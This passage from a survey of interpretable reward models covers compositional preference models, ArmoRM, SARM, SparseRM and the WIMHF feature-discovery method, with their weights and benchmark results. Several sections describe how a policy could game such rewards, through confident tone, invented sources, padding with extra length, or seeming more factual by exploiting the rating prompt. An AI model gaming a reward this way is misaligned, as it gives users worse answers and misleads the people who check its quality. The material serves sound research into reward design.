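| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
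| Understands the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

The original feature names can mislead. The largest Flan-T5 weight belongs to "fail-to-consider-context", but its scale runs from 1 for ignoring the context to 10 for considering it, so the positive weight raises the score of responses that consider the context.

Detail and factuality rank near the top with both extractors, and Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent except for a few features. Those exceptions are large. Attention to context has ten times as much weight with Flan-T5 as with GPT-3.5, helpfulness has about a seventh as much, and readability changes sign. Taken literally, the Flan-T5 weights mean that the labellers disliked readable answers and hardly cared about helpfulness, yet helpfulness alone gave a win rate of 70.7% with that extractor.

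Overlap between the features explains much of this. The researchers found that the features' ratings mostly rise and fall together. Suppose two features correlate at 0.30 and 0.28 with people's choices, and at 0.9 with each other. A linear regression gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.05, although they are almost equally good predictors. If the second feature's correlation with choices is 0.26 instead of 0.28, the weights become 0.35 and −0.05. A slight difference in how two extractors rate readability could therefore turn a positive weight into a negative one.

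The sum of the weights differs much less between GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 than the individual weights do. A response that is one standard deviation higher on all fourteen features gains 1.28 with GPT-3.5 and 1.31 with Flan-T5, giving it about a 78% chance of winning in both cases. The weights are good enough to rank responses, but it would be unwise to conclude from the GPT-3.5 column that people value detail more than three times as much as ease of understanding.

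A different kind of regression can make the weights easier to interpret. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, combine ratings from judges and existing automatic measures with partial least squares, which they chose partly because such ratings are often highly correlated. In its simplest form, it finds the weights $w$, with total length 1, that maximize

$$\mathrm{cov}(Xw,\, y)^2,$$

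where $X$ contains the standardized ratings and $y$ the human labels. Each weight is then proportional to that feature's own covariance with the labels. The two features in the example would have nearly equal weights, in the ratio 0.30 to 0.28, because they don't compete for credit. The price is that two near-duplicates count almost twice.

Ryan and colleagues' method needed only about 80 labels. On product descriptions that people had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.38 with those ratings, compared with 0.27 for a prompted judge and 0.05 for a small network that they trained directly on the labels.

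Better extractors may also keep the features apart. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared how two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rated summaries on four criteria. The average agreement between ratings on different criteria was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, where 1 means identical ratings. This was close to the figure for human experts, and the models separated the criteria far better than crowdworkers did. The paper also warns that the ratings do not reveal which criteria a model separates internally. Even when thirteen ratings are clearly distinct, the extractor's process for producing each one remains as opaque as a scalar score.

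### What fourteen weights can and cannot prevent

Korbak, one of the paper's co-authors, argues that a preference model with so few parameters is very hard to exploit. Cutting the parameters from 3 billion to 14 does remove an important source of error. The CPM can't memorize a single mislabelled pair, because changing one weight affects every pair. Ratings on the thirteen prompted features also stop at 10, so no response can get an enormous score on one by accident.

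But a policy searches over texts, and the extractor that scores those texts still has billions of parameters. If a confident tone or an invented source leads the extractor to rate a false answer 10 for factuality, the policy can get that reward whatever the feature weights are. Later work on checklist rewards tested directly for this kind of exploitation.

A model can also exploit the score through length, the only feature without a ceiling. Once the ratings approach 10, adding words is the only way left to raise the score. The feature that should discourage padding, "not too long", has a weight of only 0.016 in the GPT-3.5 version. None of this would show up with the short answers that Flan-T5-Large writes.

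A developer who notices such a problem can set the length weight to zero with one edit and easily calculate the effect on any score. Go and colleagues didn't try this, and it would probably remove only part of the preference for long answers, because longer answers also tend to earn higher ratings for detail. A developer can also track each feature during optimization. As $n$ grew, detail and attention to context rose faster than readability in the selected responses. But these measurements also come from the extractor, so a policy that had learned to exploit the factuality prompt would appear to be getting more factual.

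Go and colleagues see the hand-picked list of features as human knowledge about what makes answers good, which steers the model away from accidental patterns. But the list also limits the model, which cannot reward anything the researchers left out. None of the thirteen prompts is about safety, so a detailed, accurate and dangerous answer would score well. The researchers suggest that language models could discover the features as well as rate them, and several later projects tried this.

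Errors in the human labels also end up in the model if they follow a pattern. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined ten single-purpose judges to predict ratings by simulated people. The combination explained 57.5% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 35.3% for the best single judge. It performed well when some of the simulated people rated erratically, worse when they shifted all their ratings in one direction, and worse still when they avoided the ends of the scale. A uniform shift would cancel out in pairwise comparisons, but a shared taste for long answers would not. The combination added together one smooth curve per judge. A small neural network that could mix the judges freely explained only 0.3 percentage points more of the variation, which suggests that a readable way of combining ratings loses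 little accuracy.

Finally, a CPM depends on an extractor that may change. In all five pairs of model versions that Sunkavalli compared, the newer version was noticeably harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A provider also withdrew one model during the study. A uniform change in harshness would cancel when a CPM compares two responses. But if the new version spreads its ratings differently, or rates some features more harshly only for certain responses, the old weights no longer fit.

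### The same recipe with real users

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, includes a test against human choices, which the CPM paper lacks. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one answer used the participant's personal details and the other did not. A language model proposed about a dozen features from labelled examples, and a logistic regression learned their weights from the 291 pairs in which the participant had a clear preference.

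| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the answer without memory | 55.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, a scalar preference model | 58.8% |
| Prompted judge with the same criteria | 59.6% |
| Weighted features | 72.8% |

The researchers tested each model on participants whose choices it had not seen. With 291 pairs, the uncertainty is about 5 points either way, so the lead over the other methods is real. When ten participants repeated the task three days later, they made the same choice in 73.9% of the cases where their preference had been strong, which suggests the model did about as well as anyone could expect.

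Learning the weights mattered much more here than in the CPM experiments. The judge had the same criteria and still did barely better than always choosing the same side. A likely reason is that Claude 2's judgments of answer quality closely matched a plain helpfulness rating, while these users' preferences did not match a language model's default judgments.

The two largest weights were on having more headings (0.646) and being longer (0.571), followed by the relevance of the stored memories (0.386) and whether the answer's assumptions about the user were justified (0.323). So this model strongly favors presentation, much like the scalar models that Fein and colleagues tested, but its developers could see this immediately and report it. As with bold text in the French votes, the weights can't show whether the headings themselves pleased people.

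The researchers did not train a policy on the model, and this version could not score one response in isolation. It predicts which of two answers will win, and one of its features, the relevance of the memories to the question, doesn't depend on either answer.

### Four measurements added to a text model

Instead of replacing the network, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added features to it. They took ten existing language models and gave each one four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar in meaning it is to the prompt. With $h$ for the network's hidden state and $f$ for the four features, the score is

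$$r = w \cdot h + \phi \cdot f + \psi \cdot (h \odot f).$$

The last term lets the effect of a feature depend on the text, so a refusal can count in favour of a response to a dangerous request and against a response to a harmless one. They trained the models on HH-RLHF and measured how well the models separated chosen responses from rejected ones. The best results came from the OpenAssistant DeBERTa model that Go and colleagues had used as a gold model.

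| Inputs | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

The share of pairs ranked correctly rose by 7 to 11 percentage points for all ten models. These gains are surprisingly large, because the features hardly differ between chosen and rejected responses, and a text model can work out most of this information itself. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and similarity to the prompt was almost the same for both. The refusal detector flagged about 72–73% of responses in each group, so it probably flags many responses that aren't refusals.

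Oprea and Bâra attribute the gains to interactions, in which features that are weak alone become useful in combination. This is possible, but their table provides little support for it. Added one at a time, the features raise the AUC by 0.03, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.05, a total of 0.16. Together they raise it by only 0.10, so they overlap more than they reinforce one another. The interaction between features and text might still matter, but Oprea and Bâra did not test a version without that term. The text-only result is plausible, given the 69.25% on the model card. The 83% result needs replication, especially because the paper gives no error bars. The researchers also did not optimize a policy against any of these scores.

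The extra features also leave most of the score unexplained. To interpret it, Oprea and Bâra used SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each word contributed to a model's output. In one pair, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better, and the preferred reply suggests deep breaths and mindfulness. SHAP assigned the largest positive contribution to "alcohol", at 0.72, compared with 0.29 for "mindfulness". "Alcohol" also contributed positively in the rejected reply, where the assistant says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking.

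Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model responds to supportive framing rather than isolated words. That may be true, but they are interpreting a list of words. In a CPM, each rewarded quality has a name before anyone computes a score, whereas the term $w \cdot h$ in this hybrid is as hard to interpret as in any scalar preference model.

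## Preference models with a readable last layer: ArmoRM and SARM

In Oprea and Bâra's hybrid, most of the score came from $w \cdot h$, a weighted sum of thousands of unnamed numbers. ArmoRM and SARM also keep a trained network, but they put a layer of named quantities between its hidden state $h$ and the score. One pass through the network produces all of these quantities, whereas a compositional preference model needs a separate call for each feature. ArmoRM's developers chose 19 qualities in advance and trained the layer on ratings of those qualities. SARM learns its features without ratings, and a language model names them afterwards.

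### Nineteen ratings from one hidden state

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, wanted to use information that is lost in comparisons. The public dataset UltraFeedback contains ratings of each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Developers often convert these ratings into comparisons, where a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

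ArmoRM starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 preference model that four of its five developers had earlier helped to train with the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers froze this network and replaced its scalar head with a linear layer that has one output for each of 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. With $q$ for the vector of ratings and $W$ for the layer's weights, they minimized

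$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W^{\top} h - q \big\rVert^2,$$

using ratings from eight datasets. Since the network never changes, they could compute the hidden states once and fit the layer on an ordinary processor.

Most of the predicted ratings turned out to rise with verbosity. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

$$q_k' = q_k - \lambda_k\, q_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

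They chose $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected rating had no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. For example, if the original rating and the verbosity rating each have a standard deviation of 1 and their ordinary correlation is 0.6, then $\lambda_k = 0.6$ brings the ordinary correlation to zero. Like the length calibration that Lamparth and colleagues retested, this correction may fail among responses to the same prompt.

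### Weights that depend on the prompt

To combine the ratings, ArmoRM uses a small second network called a gate. It reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and returns 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, q_k'(x,y).$$

The researchers trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets and left everything else frozen.

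Suppose one user asks about combining two painkillers and another asks how to factor a polynomial. In both cases, response A answers directly, while response B is cautious and recommends asking an expert. For simplicity, assume each response gets the same ratings on both prompts. A gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and B gets 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety.

| Prompt | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Score of A | Score of B |
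|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Polynomial | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

B wins whenever the weight on safety exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. A model with fixed weights, such as the compositional preference model, would rank both pairs the same way.

The explanation of each score is exact. On the painkiller question, B gains 0.28 from safety and loses 0.09 from helpfulness, which gives its lead of 0.19. Explaining why the gate put 0.7 on safety is much harder, because the gate has three hidden layers and roughly 6 million unnamed weights.

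ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench in 2024. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its network scored 83.6, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge scored 84.2, and a preference model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of the improvement over the Bradley-Terry model came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3%, and from difficult chat questions, where it rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. But ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and comparisons, and there is no ordinary scalar head trained on the same data to compare it with, so we can't tell from these scores how much the named ratings helped.

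ArmoRM is no longer competitive. It scores 66.5% on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1% for the leading scalar model, which is about the same size.

### Deciding which ratings to buy

Each additional objective requires another label for every response. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* also points to a risk in collecting fewer of these labels.

 In this 2025 paper, a model with a weak multi-objective head did worse in best-of-n sampling than an ordinary scalar model.

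Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, tried to use the labelling budget more carefully. A concept-bottleneck model predicts a set of concepts that people can understand, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Their model has the same form as ArmoRM, with ten concepts and weights that depend on the prompt. They objected that ArmoRM's objectives overlap, that its ratings are spread unevenly across datasets, and that nobody had evaluated the individual ratings. For their own data, they used GPT-4o instead of human annotators to label which response in each pair was better on each concept.

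The model starts with few of these labels and requests more in rounds. The best rule for choosing them was expected information gain. Let $p(s \mid \theta)$ be the prediction for label $s$ from one plausible version $\theta$ of the model, and let $H$ be entropy, which is 0.69 for an even chance and 0 for certainty. The gain is

$$H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(s \mid \theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(s \mid \theta)\big].$$

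Suppose two versions of the model put the chance that A is more truthful at 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the gain is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37, and buying the label would help decide between them. If both versions say 0.5, the gain is zero because the label would favour neither.

Over five runs, this rule improved concept accuracy faster than choosing labels at random did, but the accuracy of the predicted preferences was about the same under every rule. A model can evidently predict preferences equally well with less accurate concepts, so a good benchmark score is little evidence that the layer's named values are right.

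### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder avoids the need for ratings. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained one on hidden states from the middle of Llama 3 models. It works as follows:

1. The encoder takes a hidden state $h$, subtracts a learned offset $b$ and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one number for each feature. There are 16 times as many features as entries in $h$, so 65,536 for the 8-billion-parameter model.
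2. It keeps the largest numbers, 192 in this case, and sets all the others to zero. The result is the vector of activations, $z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big)$.
3. The decoder assigns each feature a direction $d_i$ and adds up the active ones to approximate the original state: $\hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b$.
4. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimize the error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$.

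The autoencoder can use only 192 features for each text, so it does best if its features correspond to patterns that recur across many texts. Some of these patterns make sense to people, but the training doesn't require this.

Autoencoders usually train on the hidden state at every token. Zhang and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence, in about a billion tokens of web text, because they wanted features of whole passages rather than single words.

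### From features to a score

To build SARM, the researchers removed all layers above the middle of the network and attached the encoder there. A linear head then turns the activations at the last token of the response into a score:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

They trained the head and the remaining layers on 80,000 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the encoder stayed frozen.

After this training, the researchers named the features by running SARM on RM-Bench, collecting passages that activated each feature, and asking GPT-4o to describe the common pattern. Feature 58353, "calculations and programming", has a weight of $+8.01 \times 10^{-4}$. Feature 17289, "harmful actions and advice", has a weight of $-8.77 \times 10^{-4}$. If a response activated them at strengths of 1,000 and 500, they would contribute 0.80 and −0.44, or 0.36 in total.

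Doubling the weight on harmful advice would lower that total to −0.08 and leave the score of any response without the feature unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of edit on a safety-related feature. On RewardBench 2, the scores of preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. But those other scores included the scores of rejected answers to the same safety prompts, along with answers to every other kind of prompt. If the rejected safety answers gained as much as the preferred ones, the edit would not have improved any ranking, and this could easily go unnoticed in the pooled distribution.

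The table compares the accuracy of SARM and other preference models on RewardBench 2. The earlier Skywork model and SARM's published training comparisons come from the same team.

| Preference model | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 66.5% |
| SARM with a randomly initialized encoder | 68.4% |
| SARM with an autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5% |
| Earlier Skywork scalar model, 8B | 71.8% |
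| SARM, 4.3B | 73.6% |
| Leading scalar model, 8B | 84.1% |

SARM slightly outperformed the earlier Skywork model, though it has only a little over half as many parameters. Most of its lead came from questions with several correct answers. The randomly initialized encoder reached 68.4% without any features learned from text, so the autoencoder's learned features add about five points.

SARM's accuracy is also less impressive on other data. When another group trained it on the public Preference-700K collection, it ranked 75.7% of test pairs correctly, compared with 83.5% for a single scalar head. The scalar head had an advantage, though, because it was built on a network that was already a strong preference model.

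SARM's explanations could probably be shorter with little loss of accuracy. In a version built on a smaller model, reducing the number of active features from 144 to 48 lowered accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.0%. A person checking a score would have a third as many terms to read, though Zhang and colleagues kept 144 to reconstruct the hidden state more faithfully.

### A cheaper version that is harder to read

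In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, without training an autoencoder or a language model themselves. They counted how often each feature was active in preferred and rejected responses, then kept the 128 features most associated with preferred responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. For a new response, they measured how far its hidden state pointed along each feature's direction, and a small network turned these measurements into a score.

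Only this last network needs training. It has roughly 130,000 weights, and about 1,000 labelled pairs were enough. Its loss is $\max(0,\, \gamma - g)$, where $g$ is the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The loss is zero once the gap reaches $\gamma$, which keeps the gap from growing without limit.

The researchers compared several inputs to the final network, using Gemma 2 9B. The three test sets cover safety, adversarial requests and common misconceptions.

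| Input to the final network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Feature activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions came within three points of the selected ones, so again most of the accuracy doesn't require meaningful features. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more robust when a policy writes new responses. They used each preference model to filter training pairs for DPO, and on SafeRLHF the resulting policy scored 79.9% with the selected directions and 78.7% with the whole hidden state. With a test set of 1,000 pairs, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

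SparseRM is also less transparent than SARM. Its final network mixes the directions in 512 hidden units, so the score is not a sum of separate contributions. A hidden state can also point partly along a direction even when the encoder has set the corresponding feature to zero, so a name based on the texts that activate a feature may not describe what SparseRM measures.

### Experts that learn their own specialities

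Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, reuse ArmoRM's structure but train on ordinary comparisons instead of ratings. Their model has several linear heads, called experts, on top of a frozen preference model. A router sets each expert's weight based on the prompt, as ArmoRM's gate does. The experts have no names when training starts.

Such experts end up nearly identical when trained in the usual way, and the router weights them almost equally. To prevent this, the researchers added three penalties to the loss. One pushes the router to use few experts for each prompt, another pushes it to use all of them across the dataset, and a third reduces agreement between experts about which responses are better.

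They first tested this on SHP, using questions from four broad areas: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. Without area labels, the penalized model learned at least one expert for each area. On average, 84.8% of the 50 prompts that relied most on a given expert came from that expert's main area, compared with 60.8% without the penalties. The penalties lowered overall accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, mainly because the router did not always pick the best expert for academic and professional questions. On Preference-700K, with 20 experts, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

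In the human study, five annotators with degrees in computer science or linguistics evaluated five random experts from each model. For each expert, they rated the coherence of the ten prompts that relied on it most, then rated a description written by a language model. The penalized experts' prompts were rated significantly more coherent than those of the other models. Their descriptions also got the highest ratings, but not by a statistically significant margin. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the experts have recognizable specialities than that their labels are better.

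The researchers recombined the experts for new preferences by adjusting only the router, using 50 examples of an attribute such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy over seven attributes rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with gains of 15.3 points for SARM and 0.6 for ArmoRM. ArmoRM probably gained so little because its weights cannot be negative. If all 19 ratings are higher for the same response, no choice of weights can reverse the ranking.

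Most of the descriptions cover only the prompt. "Asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" tells a developer when an expert is active but not which solutions it favours. In August 2026 the same group addressed this in *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026). For each expert, they selected the response pairs with the largest value of

$$\pi_k(x)\,\big|r_k(x,y_c) - r_k(x,y_r)\big|,$$

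where $\pi_k$ is the expert's weight and $r_k$ its score. An expert with a weight of 0.01 and a gap of 20 gets 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.8 and a gap of 1 gets 0.8, because it affects the final score more. The researchers also applied their three penalties to these contributions instead of the router's weights. The resulting descriptions mention responses, as in "concise, specific recommendations rather than lengthy lists or explanations".

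### Whether the labels are accurate

Some of SARM's published labels fit their own examples poorly. Feature 60427 is labeled "ethical considerations", but one of the passages that activates it is a routine offer to answer further questions. If the feature mainly detects polite endings, the reward labeled as ethics is actually for politeness. Feature 13950, labeled "derogatory and offensive", activates on a mild joke about tourists in a bar. A sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

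*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) is more cautious about such labels. One of its features responds to words like "formula" and "remember" but also to common function words, and the paper calls its interpretation suggestive rather than definitive.

*Beyond Routing Weights* measured label accuracy more systematically. It had a language model judge whether new examples matched each label, then correlated those judgements with how strongly the labelled feature or expert responded. It also removed one feature or expert at a time and counted how often the preference model's choice changed on the examples most associated with it.

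| Labelled component | Label accuracy, Preference-700K | Label accuracy, Reddit | Choices changed by removal, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM features | 0.06 | 0.16 | 1.4% |
| Experts labelled by prompt | 0.26 | 0.34 | 2.2% |
| Experts labelled by contribution | 0.36 | 0.42 | 7.2% |

SARM's labels are of very little help in predicting when its features will be active. The evidence for this comes from a competing group and a single training run, but it is consistent with the poor examples in SARM's own paper. Removing one feature also rarely has much effect, as expected when a score is the sum of well over a hundred.

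Even the best correlations are modest, and some failures don't show up in the averages. In the June study, one expert was labeled as covering technical advice on software, yet it tended to give *less* weight to prompts that matched its label, with a correlation of −0.19. The measure also depends on its settings. Labels based on prompts averaged 0.38 in June and 0.26 in August on the same dataset, after the researchers changed the judge and the type of correlation, among other things.

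### A readable layer on an unreadable network

Even if the labels were accurate, they would explain only the last step of the computation. ArmoRM computes its safety rating from $h$ just as a scalar preference model computes its score, so the rating is equally opaque. If the safest answers in the training data were mostly refusals, the rating might respond to apologetic phrasing, which would still appear as "safety" in the breakdown. ArmoRM was also among the models in which Nadaf found that the largest contributors to a score were not the ones with the largest causal effects.

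SARM has a similar problem. Its encoder is frozen, but the layers that feed it continue to change as the model learns from comparisons. Those layers could learn to activate a positively weighted feature for any property that is more common in preferred responses, including length, without changing the encoder or the weight. Researchers could notice this when they name the features after training, but only if the passages they collect include the new behaviour.

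Developers can still use the labels to find faults. Among the 20 experts that *Beyond Routing Weights* trained on Preference-700K, one favours "lengthy, conversational elaborations rather than concise, direct answers", and another favours broad, tangential exposition over following instructions. A developer could test both descriptions on new response pairs and, if they are accurate, reduce those experts' weights. With an ordinary scalar head, the developer would have to suspect each fault before looking for it.

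## Finding the features in the data: What's In My Human Feedback

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a method for finding features in the comparisons themselves, before anyone trains a preference model. Naming the parts of a preference model reveals a fault only after training. For each dataset, WIMHF describes 16 to 31 features and estimates how much each one raises or lowers a response's chance of winning. If the labellers favoured bulleted lists, a developer could see this before training and decide whether to relabel those pairs.

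### Measurable and expressed preferences

A dataset can only reveal preferences about features that vary within its pairs. If both responses to every prompt use bulleted lists, the labels don't show whether people prefer lists. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary between paired responses *measurable preferences*, and the features that predict people's choices *expressed preferences*. If half the pairs contrast a list with a paragraph and labellers pick each equally often, a preference about lists is measurable but not expressed.

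Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and responses, so developers can check them before paying for labels. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of conversations about values, received the same instruction but saw different kinds of responses. PRISM's responses were sampled from 21 language models at a setting that makes outputs more random. They differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with topics such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to write four responses with diverse values. Their style is fairly constant, but they differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

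### From two responses to a named feature

WIMHF turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text. It then subtracts the embedding of response B from that of response A and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder rewrites each difference as a combination of about four active features out of 32.

What's In My Human Feedback needs far fewer features than SARM's autoencoder because two answers to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways than web text in general. Raising the number from 32 to 128 did not improve predictions of people's choices, though it produced 72 distinct features instead of 24 on Community Alignment. The sign of a feature's value shows which answer has more of that feature. If feature $j$ detects emojis, a positive $z_j$ means that A uses more of them, a negative one means that B does, and zero means no difference.

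The next step is to name the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, then repeats this with other examples to produce five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, GPT-5 mini reads 300 new pairs and marks whether the description fits response A better (+1), response B better (−1) or neither (0). The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's *fidelity*. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

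This test is fairly easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description needs a correlation of only about 0.18, which accounts for 3% of the variation in the feature. The average fidelity was 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features passed. Applying the same procedure to principal components of the embedding differences gave an average of 0.13, and only about five passed. Movva and colleagues advise treating a description as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

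The last step relates each feature to people's choices. With $\ell$ for the difference in word count between the two responses, WIMHF fits

$$P(y_A \succ y_B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

separately for each feature. The length term prevents a feature such as "gives a detailed explanation" from getting credit just because detailed responses are longer. To make $\beta_j$ easier to read, the researchers convert it into a change in win rate: A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more. Because the order of the responses is random, a change of −31 percentage points means that, at equal length, the response with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time.

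### How much the features explain

The researchers used all the features together to predict held-out choices, and compared the result with a 3-billion-parameter Llama preference model fine-tuned on the same data. The last column shows the features' gain in AUC over guessing (0.5), divided by the preference model's gain.

| Dataset | WIMHF features | Full embeddings | Preference model | Share of the gain |
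|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (from SHP) | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The 67% that Movva and colleagues report is the average of the five shares. Taking the ratio of the average gains instead gives 65%, which is almost the same, but the share varies widely between datasets. On LMArena, a handful of features predicts choices almost as well as a trained network. On HH-RLHF, the features miss 70% of what the network can predict, so they give a very incomplete account of what its labellers wanted.

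Most of the drop in performance on HH-RLHF happens before the autoencoder, since the full embeddings also do much worse than the preference model. One possible reason is that WIMHF ignores the prompt. Adding terms that let the effect of a response's embedding depend on the prompt raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. That closes only a fifth of the gap to the preference model, though a better way of including the prompt might close more.

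WIMHF also excludes prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because an embedding is unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. When Wang and colleagues tested WIMHF alongside their sparse experts on Preference-700K, which contains many such prompts, it ranked 60.4% of pairs correctly, well below both SARM and a single scalar head. They object that its autoencoder learns features without using the preference labels, so the features may be irrelevant to people's choices. This is intentional, because WIMHF's list of measurable preferences should include differences that nobody turned out to care about.

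Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response, which allows an independent check of the features. GPT-5 compared 5,000 of these explanations with the four features most active in the same pair of responses and found at least one match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The active features therefore tend to concern things that annotators noticed. But they may not explain the choice, because the instructions counted a match regardless of direction, so an annotator who praised a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI".

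### What people preferred

The table lists some of the expressed preferences. The share of pairs is how often the feature was active.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
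| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48 | 16% |

The strongest preference on LMArena is against refusals, some of which may have been unnecessary. In the pairs with the highest feature values, though, one response typically refuses a toxic request and the other complies, and visitors almost always voted for the one that complied. They also voted against responses that avoided sexual content, and this effect remained after the researchers controlled for refusals. HH-RLHF labellers instead tended to choose the response that refused a violent or illegal request.

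Fein and colleagues tested five preference models, and all five penalized hedging. The HH-RLHF result on uncertainty helps explain how this happens. The labellers may have wanted an answer where one was possible, but a preference model could learn that any expression of doubt is bad.

These effects are correlations, so they don't show why annotators preferred one response to another. Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject responses that mention sustainability, probably because the mentions were irrelevant. In the published examples, users ask for formal outfits or help with building a website, and the rejected response talks about thrift shops or web hosts that run on renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. WIMHF doesn't use the prompt, so someone has to look at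 the pairs to tell irrelevant mentions of sustainability from relevant ones. A preference model trained on this data might penalize sustainability even when the user asks about it.

WIMHF seems better than simpler methods at finding specific preferences like these. Of 50 WIMHF features (the ten strongest in each of five datasets), 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles.

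### What happens when developers mix datasets

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features from different datasets aren't directly comparable. To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues picked 12 general features. For 10,000 random pairs per dataset, they had GPT-5 mini mark which response showed each feature more. Giving a flippant joke instead of substantive advice raised a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena visitors strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it.

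These differences can arise even when people don't disagree. The same person might enjoy a joke on a forum and dislike one in an answer about abortion. A preference model takes the prompt as input, so it could learn both preferences if the prompts are different enough. If the prompts are too similar, the model has to average the preferences.

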